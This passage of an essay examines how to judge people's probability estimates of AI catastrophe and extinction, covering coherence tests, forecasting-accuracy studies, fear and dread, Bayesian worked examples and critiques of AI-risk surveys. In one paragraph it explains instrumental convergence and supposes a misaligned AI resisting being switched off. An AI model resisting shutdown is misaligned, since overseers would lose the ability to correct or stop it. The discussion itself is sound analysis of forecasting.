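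The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic answers 0.1% to all four questions, agrees with B about timing and escalation, and thinks transformative AI has a 0.125% chance of causing a catastrophe. The figures rebuilt from these views are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.015% and 0.03%, so the sceptic's answers are as far out of proportion as B's.

### An exercise with seven superforecasters

The last stage of *Conditional Trees* came close to a reconstruction test. The researchers chose four events that could signal greater danger from AI. In one, AI systems cause more than a million unintended deaths, and experts then judge that the world's response has done little to prevent a repeat. In another, experts conclude that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap. Each event could either happen or not, which gave 16 possible scenarios. Seven superforecasters estimated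 the probability of each scenario and the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 if that scenario occurred.

The researchers made sure the scenario probabilities added up to 100% and showed each person the overall chance of extinction their answers implied. Five of the seven kept their overall figure from an earlier survey. One raised it from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, which increased the group's average from about 0.25% to 0.94%.

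McCaslin and colleagues say that the two increases could have come from thinking through the scenarios or from events in the more than six months since the earlier survey, and there was no comparison group to separate these explanations. If the exercise was the cause, two sceptics' earlier estimates were about a quarter of what their own more detailed beliefs implied. Both estimates rose, so rebuilding an answer may not always calm a person down.

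The exercise covered one severity and one deadline, so it can't show whether equal answers would stay equal when people rebuild them from their parts. The participants also saw the implied total, so they could have adjusted the parts until the total looked right.

### Do coherent people forecast better?

The reconstruction test is of interest mainly if people whose probabilities fit together forecast better than others. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) reviewed earlier studies and found that most reported only a loose connection between coherence and accuracy. They then gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates reasoning problems, such as working out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. The superforecasters did as well as the other groups or better. But they had also worked in teams, while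 the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, so the comparison doesn't separate personal traits from the effects of teamwork and training.

A questionnaire built to measure coherence provides more direct evidence. In a poster on an early version, Ho and Budescu (2020) describe items on five topics, including how probabilities should change with the time horizon. When 243 members of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open took the questionnaire, their scores had a correlation of −0.41 with their Brier scores, so more coherent people tended to be more accurate. Coherence scores were more strongly related to accuracy than were scores for numeracy or on a test of whether people reflect before answering. Still, a correlation of −0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in accuracy.

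*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) reports the same pattern in three forecasting tournaments that rewarded good performance. In all three, the questionnaire explained differences in accuracy better than any other personal trait or demographic measure collected.

When a forecaster has a track record, it is a better guide to accuracy than coherence is. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) lists coherence among several predictors of accuracy but says that past accuracy is consistently a better predictor than any of them. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, so coherence is more useful there, but for the same reason nobody has checked whether it predicts accuracy over such a long period.

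An experiment with general-knowledge questions helps explain why more coherent answers tend to be more accurate, and suggests how an interviewer should arrange the questions. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, reanalysed the answers of 58 students on 60 topics. For each topic, the students gave the probability that each of four related statements was true. The statements for one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Armstrong was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one or the other.

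Some students rated the four statements in a row, while others went through all the other topics before returning to the next statement in a set. Collins and colleagues averaged the students' answers, giving more weight to the coherent ones. This reduced the error by up to 21% compared with a simple average, and it worked better when the related statements were far apart. A student who knows that it was Armstrong will give consistent answers wherever the statements appear, but one who is guessing can make neighbouring answers fit more easily than answers 60 questions apart.

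An interviewer should therefore separate the headline questions from those on arrival, misalignment and escalation, ideally with many unrelated questions in between. If B sees them together, B may notice how the probabilities multiply and adjust the answers to fit, so the test would measure B's skill at arithmetic.

People can also be coherent without knowing anything. Collins and colleagues point out that a student who answers 50% every time is coherent about a statement and its opposite, because the two answers add up to 100%. But the same student is incoherent when asked about Armstrong, Aldrin, and "one or the other", because the third answer should be the sum of the first two, which is 100%. Someone who answers 10% to every question about AI is also incoherent if the questions split a catastrophe into steps. A 10% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe given arrival imply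 a 1% chance of arrival followed by catastrophe, not 10%.

More questions won't expose someone who is confident but wrong. A student who is sure that Aldrin walked on the moon before Armstrong will give coherent answers, and so will someone who is sure of a mistaken theory about AI.

The students' coherence on other topics did little to predict their accuracy on a given topic, and predicted almost nothing when related statements appeared together. The coherence questionnaire was more successful, but it was designed for this purpose and most of the people who took it were practised forecasters. For judging one person's views on AI, their answers about AI are probably more useful than a high score on a general test.

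Tests of AI forecasters provide evidence about which kinds of coherence matter most. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested a range of language models against ten logical rules and measured how far each model broke them. It then compared the violations with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. A high correlation in the table means that models that broke the rule less also tended to forecast better.

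| Rule | Correlation, prediction-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(X) = its average over whether Y happens, weighted by the chance of Y | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Equal answers always satisfy the first rule, so it can't be used to distinguish A from B. The three-event rule has the same form as the reconstruction test, which multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance of catastrophe given arrival and the chance of extinction given both. Models that followed the three-event rule were considerably more accurate. Asking for answers with and without misalignment relies on the last rule, but following that rule was almost useless as a sign of accuracy. This may be partly because a model can satisfy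 it by answering 50% to everything.

The number of models was small, and better models may simply do better at both tasks. But the models' error rates on a general exam correlated with their Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional rules seem to capture more than general ability. Forcing a model to obey a few of the rules did not reliably make it more accurate, so coherence was a sign of good forecasting in these models but not the cause of it.

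FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* goes beyond logical rules. Suppose an AI forecaster gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers break no logical rule, but together they imply that if Russia invades any of these countries, there is an 88% chance that it will invade Austria, which is absurd.

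FutureSearch used an AI system to find and repair clashes of this kind in the forecasts of nine AI agents. The agents that needed smaller repairs were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The average change per question was 0.96 percentage points for the most accurate agent and 2.04 for the least accurate. The system must have used its own knowledge of the world to decide what counted as a clash, so the size of the repairs didn't depend only on how well an agent's forecasts agreed with each other.

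An 8% chance of AI catastrophe and a 7% chance of extinction have the same ratio as the probabilities in the Russian example, and they imply that a catastrophe would have an 88% chance of killing everyone. Everyone knows enough about Austria to reject the 88% there, but informed people disagree about whether it is right for AI. An observer therefore has to ask what the respondent thinks about escalation before judging the pair.

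### Does fear make answers equal?

Fearful people tend to give higher probabilities to bad outcomes. *What's the Risk?*, an article on fear and judgment, cites studies in which more fearful people gave higher estimates of the chance of failing an exam and, after the September 2001 attacks, of the risk from terrorism. According to its full title, fearful people "generally overestimate negative outcomes", which suggests that the effect extends beyond the thing a person fears. That would fit the prediction that general anxiety raises probability estimates for unrelated hazards.

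But fear can raise answers without making them more equal. Suppose a calm person gives 2% and 5% for extinction by 2050 and 2100, and 8% and 15% for catastrophe by the same dates. If fear doubles every figure, the lowest is still about an eighth of the highest. If fear adds ten points to each, the answers become 12%, 15%, 18% and 25%, and the lowest is almost half of the highest. Fear brings answers proportionally closer only if it acts more like adding than multiplying, and a study that reports only higher estimates can't show which it does.

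Dread might not grow with the severity of a disaster. Across nine experiments on diseases, earthquakes and factory accidents, *The Risks We Dread* found that people dread events that threaten roughly 100 to 150 people, about the size of a typical social circle. The paper suggests this is because losing one's whole group was often fatal in early human history, though it allows that people may just find larger numbers hard to grasp.

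An AI catastrophe and extinction are both far above that size, so they could cause similar dread. The same finding implies that an AI accident that killed 120 people could cause as much dread as either. Someone who turns dread directly into a percentage should therefore give all three about the same probability, while someone who believes in escalation should give the accident a much higher probability than the other two. The experiments measured dread but didn't show that people convert it into probabilities.

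Strong feelings can also make people ignore probabilities they are given. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* describes this effect, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called probability neglect. It cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the appeal of an emotionally charged outcome barely depended on whether its chance was 1% or 99%. Participants in that experiment judged how good or bad a prospect was, whereas respondents to the AI questions have to estimate the probability themselves. The result therefore makes the affective reading more plausible but doesn't test it.

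None of this work measured both dread and the probabilities people gave to AI disasters of different severities over different time horizons. The Rethink Priorities poll came closer, but it measured only worry in daily life and had no question about a catastrophe with survivors.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether dread makes answers equal. Researchers could show half of the participants a frightening film about something unrelated to AI, such as a shipwreck, to increase their dread without changing their evidence about AI. Everyone would then answer the four headline questions and one about 2030. If dread makes answers equal, the horizon and severity ratios should be closer to 1 among those who saw the film. If it only makes people more pessimistic, the viewers' answers should be higher, but the ratios should be about the same in both groups.

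## How strong is the evidence from equal answers, and how can the test mislead?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, nobody can say how often dread produces equal answers. But an observer can still use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, to work out how strongly to weigh equal answers as evidence under different assumptions.

### How far a flat answer should change an observer's mind

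In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people each give a probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 and another by 2100. Of these people, 300 answer from feeling and 700 from their beliefs about AI. Nearly equal probabilities come from 80% of the first group (240 people) and 20% of the second (140 people). Someone who gives nearly equal probabilities therefore has a 240/380 chance, or 63%, of having answered from feeling, compared with 30% before their answers are known.

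If F means that a person answered from feeling and E that the answers were equal, the calculation is:

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / [P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | not F) × P(not F)]

= (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Now suppose that belief in imminent transformative AI spreads, so that 60% of the people who reason give equal answers. They produce 420 equal answers instead of 140, and the chance that an equal answer came from feeling falls to 240/660, or 36%. The people who go by feeling answer as they did before, but their answers are harder to pick out because more people now have a good reason to give the same ones.

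An observer therefore has to consider who is answering. If people expect transformative AI by 2030, an observer can learn very little from their equal answers for 2050 and 2100. The same answers are more suspicious in a group that shares the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Shorter timelines don't make equal answers for catastrophe and extinction any less suspicious.

The reconstruction test, which rebuilds the headline numbers from a person's other beliefs, adds evidence. Suppose that, among the people who gave the original 380 flat answers, 90% of the reasoners and 30% of the others pass the test.

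| | From feeling | From reasoning | Chance of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Flat answer | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Flat answer, passes the test | 72 | 126 | 36% |
| Flat answer, fails the test | 168 | 14 | 92% |

Passing the test roughly offsets the suspicion that the flat answer raised, but more than a third of the people who pass still went by feeling. Failing is much stronger evidence than passing, at least with these pass rates.

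### Do most people calculate at all?

Critics of AI risk surveys would start far above 30%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyze the risk carefully, and objects that nobody asks them to back up their predictions.

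Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call these probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, without quantitative models. They think the tournament's medians mostly reflect how much different groups worry about AI.

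If 90% of all people answered from feeling, the share would be 97% among those who gave equal answers and 92% among those who also passed the reconstruction test. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor will therefore learn little from the test.

AI Impacts found that among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. It uses this to show that people preoccupied with AI risk didn't produce the headline figure. But the result also supports Dietterich, since people who had at most discussed the subject a few times can hardly have analysed it carefully. Either most people's rough impression matches the number they would reach with further thought, or 5% is a comfortable way to say "unlikely but worrying".

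Still, people can reason without a quantitative model. Narayanan and Kapoor mention, among other speculations, that AI might look for resources in space, which would make it less dangerous to people on Earth. A person could base a probability on that rough argument about escalation. Fretting alone also doesn't explain why the tournament's medians fell so steeply for worse outcomes or earlier deadlines.

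Some flat answers may result from a vague question. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complained that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do, or when. Respondents who don't know which AI the question is about can't say much about its timing. Separate questions on arrival, misalignment and escalation supply some of the missing detail.

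### Reasons that come after the number

A person who has answered 10% four times may invent beliefs to support those answers, without meaning to deceive anyone. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) showed how readily people can do something similar with moral opinions.

Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that large-scale government surveillance of email and internet traffic ought to be forbidden as a means to combat crime and terrorism. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. This exposed reversed versions of those statements next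 to the participants' unchanged ratings, so that a rating given to forbidding surveillance now applied to permitting it.

The researchers then asked each participant to read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explain the ratings. Participants missed about half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Participants missed reversals of strong opinions too. The average unnoticed reversal moved a person 4.4 points along the scale, and people missed almost a third of the reversals when they had originally chosen 1 or 9.

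Three raters judged the recorded explanations without knowing the original answers. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

Hall and colleagues note that their results seem to support theories in which a gut feeling produces the answer and the reasons come later. But they also point out that if people had strong gut feelings about surveillance, the reversed statement should have felt wrong to them, and often it didn't. People may therefore invent a fluent explanation even when they had little feeling to begin with.

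People probably find it harder to invent probabilities that fit together than to invent reasons, but an interviewer can still check for invented probabilities by asking a random half of respondents the headline questions first and the other half the supporting questions first. If those who answer the headline questions first think AI will arrive sooner, or that fewer people would survive, than the other half do, giving the headline numbers is probably changing their supporting beliefs.

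Low confidence might be another clue that an answer was invented. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment in Argentina, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and found that participants were less confident about reversed answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal. But low confidence in a belief about AI is weak evidence of invention, because honest answers to most of these questions are also very uncertain.

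Questions about worry should come last. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, asked Americans how likely they thought various factual claims were, such as that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour. Some participants first said how far they agreed with related moral statements, such as that people should be free to migrate between countries. The average gap between the beliefs of the political left and right was 0.47 points on a five-point scale among these participants, compared with 0.27 points among those who weren't asked the moral questions first.

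The overall distribution of beliefs hardly changed because the two sides moved in opposite directions. Opening an interview with "How worried are you about AI?" could similarly raise worried people's probabilities and lower sceptics', and the average might hardly change.

### When dread changes the supporting beliefs

A more serious problem is that dread may alter a person's beliefs about timing and escalation before the interview begins. Reordering the questions won't help in that case, because the person sincerely holds those beliefs.

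In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe an experiment in which people read an essay arguing either that the death penalty is wrong in itself or that it is right in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence or mistaken convictions, but readers' moral judgments still changed their factual beliefs about both. People who read that the death penalty is wrong became more inclined to think that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime, and people who read the opposite essay became less inclined to think so.

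Dread of AI could act in the same way as a moral judgment. Suppose a person, when calm, puts the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050 at 40%, the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives at 5%, and the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction at 40%. Those beliefs imply a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 0.8% chance of extinction. If dread raises the three figures to 90%, 11% and 95%, the implied chances become 9.9% and 9.4%. The person then answers 10% to both questions and passes the test.

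The test can't detect this, because it only compares a person's beliefs with one another. Beliefs about other dangers might help, but they are hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that tournament participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Either a fearful temperament or a considered view that governments handle emergencies badly would explain that pattern.

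A better check is to ask about non-frightening consequences of the same beliefs. Someone who is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2050 should also expect it to transform office work and medicine by then, and perhaps to change their own retirement plans. If they expect powerful AI only when the question is about disaster, dread is a likely explanation.

### Reasoners who fail, and people who do both

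Someone who has thought carefully can fail the test by rounding. Suppose a person rounds every probability to the nearest ten percentage points and gives AI a 90% chance of arriving, a 10% chance of then causing a catastrophe, and a 90% chance of killing everyone if a catastrophe occurs. The product is 8.1%. But the unrounded figures could have been as low as 85%, 5% and 85%, which multiply to 3.6%, or nearly as high as 95%, 15% and 95%, which multiply to 13.5%. An examiner who expects a match within one percentage point will fail many careful people who round.

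Others may make mistakes when multiplying. An interviewer can show people the rebuilt figures and ask which numbers they want to change. Someone who only rounded can then give a more precise number. But everyone else could also make up numbers that fit better, so the interviewer should keep a record of the original answers.

These problems affect how strong the evidence from a pass or failure is. The table starts from the 63% chance of feeling after a flat answer. As before, the pass rates are illustrative.

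| Situation | Pass rate, feeling | Pass rate, reasoning | Chance of feeling after a pass | Chance of feeling after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 90% | 36% | 92% |
| Dread often changes supporting beliefs | 70% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Reasoners often round or multiply badly | 30% | 60% | 46% | 75% |
| Both problems | 70% | 60% | 67% | 56% |

In the last row, a pass slightly raises the chance that the answer came from feeling, instead of lowering it. This would happen if frightened people had absorbed a tidy story about AI while reasonable people had messier beliefs. Anyone using the test on a large scale should first measure the pass rates, perhaps with people whose forecasting methods are already known.

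The table also treats feeling and reasoning as alternatives, when most people presumably use both. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies in which people chose general principles that supported the conclusions they preferred. Political liberals, for instance, were more likely to endorse sacrificing one man to save a larger number of people when the man had a stereotypically White American name. Many philosophers defend saving the larger number, but the participants' sympathies affected when they used that principle.

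A person might have a sound argument for a short transition window and also dread AI. Suppose they would give 4.8% for 2050 and 5% for 2100 when calm, but dread doubles these to 9.6% and 10%. Dread makes the answers high, but they are nearly equal because of the argument about timing. There is then no single correct answer to whether feeling or reasoning produced them. It is more useful to ask how their level and ratio would each change if the dread faded.

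### Sceptics who answer nearly zero

Sceptics' answers need a finer scale than whole percentages. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance to a catastrophe by 2100 could think extinction by 2050 is a thousand times less likely, but both answers would round to 0%.

Suppose 30% of sceptics answer from irritation or dismissal, and 80% of those give flat answers. If answering in whole percentages makes 70% of the other sceptics look flat too, a flat answer raises the probability that a sceptic is answering from irritation or dismissal only from 30% to 33%. If sceptics answer in the form "1 in X" instead, and only 20% of the others give flat answers, that probability rises to 63%, as it did for dread.

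The new format could change the answers, though. AI Impacts reports that one group of respondents gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". It adds that researchers seem to have observed this only once, and that the lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable. If the format divides all four answers by the same amount, their ratios stay the same. Otherwise, whether a sceptic's answers look nearly equal may depend on the format.

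Some sceptics may not have the supporting beliefs the test requires. In Field's survey, the AI experts least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. A sceptic who has never considered why a misaligned AI might resist being switched off may give 0.1% to dismiss the subject politely.

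But unfamiliarity with a term doesn't prove dismissal. An expert could have good technical reasons to doubt that AI will have goals of its own, or could have decided long ago that the literature wasn't worth reading. The most concerned experts in the survey were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, which might lead them to overestimate what AI will soon be able to do. In both cases, the interviewer should explain the relevant idea before asking for the probabilities.

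How a sceptic would respond to new evidence can also show that their estimates conflict. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by a product manager at Metaculus, describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it did. The cyberattack scenario alone therefore contributes a risk of 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. This is ten times the sceptic's original estimate of the total risk, so they fail the reconstruction test.

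The essay presents the example as a reasonable pair of beliefs, which shows how easily such a mismatch goes unnoticed at very low probabilities. (It also calls the change a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent.)

Narayanan and Kapoor list many reasons why forecasters may overestimate AI risk but don't discuss reasons why they may underestimate it. They justify this by saying that people who want governments to restrict AI must defend the high estimates they rely on. That argument is about who has to justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think that worrying about AI risk distorts forecasters' probabilities more than dismissing it does.

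### Coherent beliefs can be false

A person can pass the test with timelines that are badly wrong, and even experienced forecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned AI's performance on tests, including when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% probability, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, where hydrogen stayed more expensive than they expected, so they weren't pessimistic about all innovation.

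A superforecaster with long timelines could therefore have given coherent answers that rose steeply between 2050 and 2100 while underestimating how quickly AI would improve. Equal answers based on short timelines might have reflected a more accurate view of AI progress. Fast progress on tests doesn't establish when transformative AI will arrive, but it should shift people's estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between forecasters' short-run accuracy and the risks they gave for 2100. Short-run accuracy therefore gives little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. The finding is only preliminary, because few questions about AI have resolved.

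Forecasting scores are also poor at detecting when someone overestimates very low probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the truth. The other never goes below 1%, so an event with a true chance of one in a million gets 1%. Their forecasts differ for only 1% of events, and their scores are almost the same. If ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, telling them apart takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts with a logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score. With ε at 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

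Therefore, no real track record could show whether someone routinely exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and that governments should ignore surveys that report only averages.

AI Impacts replies that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. It agrees that the figures are rough but thinks they are still informative because they refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. On this defence, a survey can be evidence of what researchers believe even if it is a poor guide to what will happen.

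The two sides disagree less about how to improve the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones can be measured, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available but recommends ways to express uncertainty besides a single probability. One simple option is a range. Someone who answers "between 1% and 30%" to all four questions may not know enough to give them different answers.

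Milestone forecasts could gradually show whether A's short timelines or B's longer ones are more accurate. They will provide much less evidence about A's 95% probability that a catastrophe would end in extinction, because no milestone in the next two years is likely to test it.
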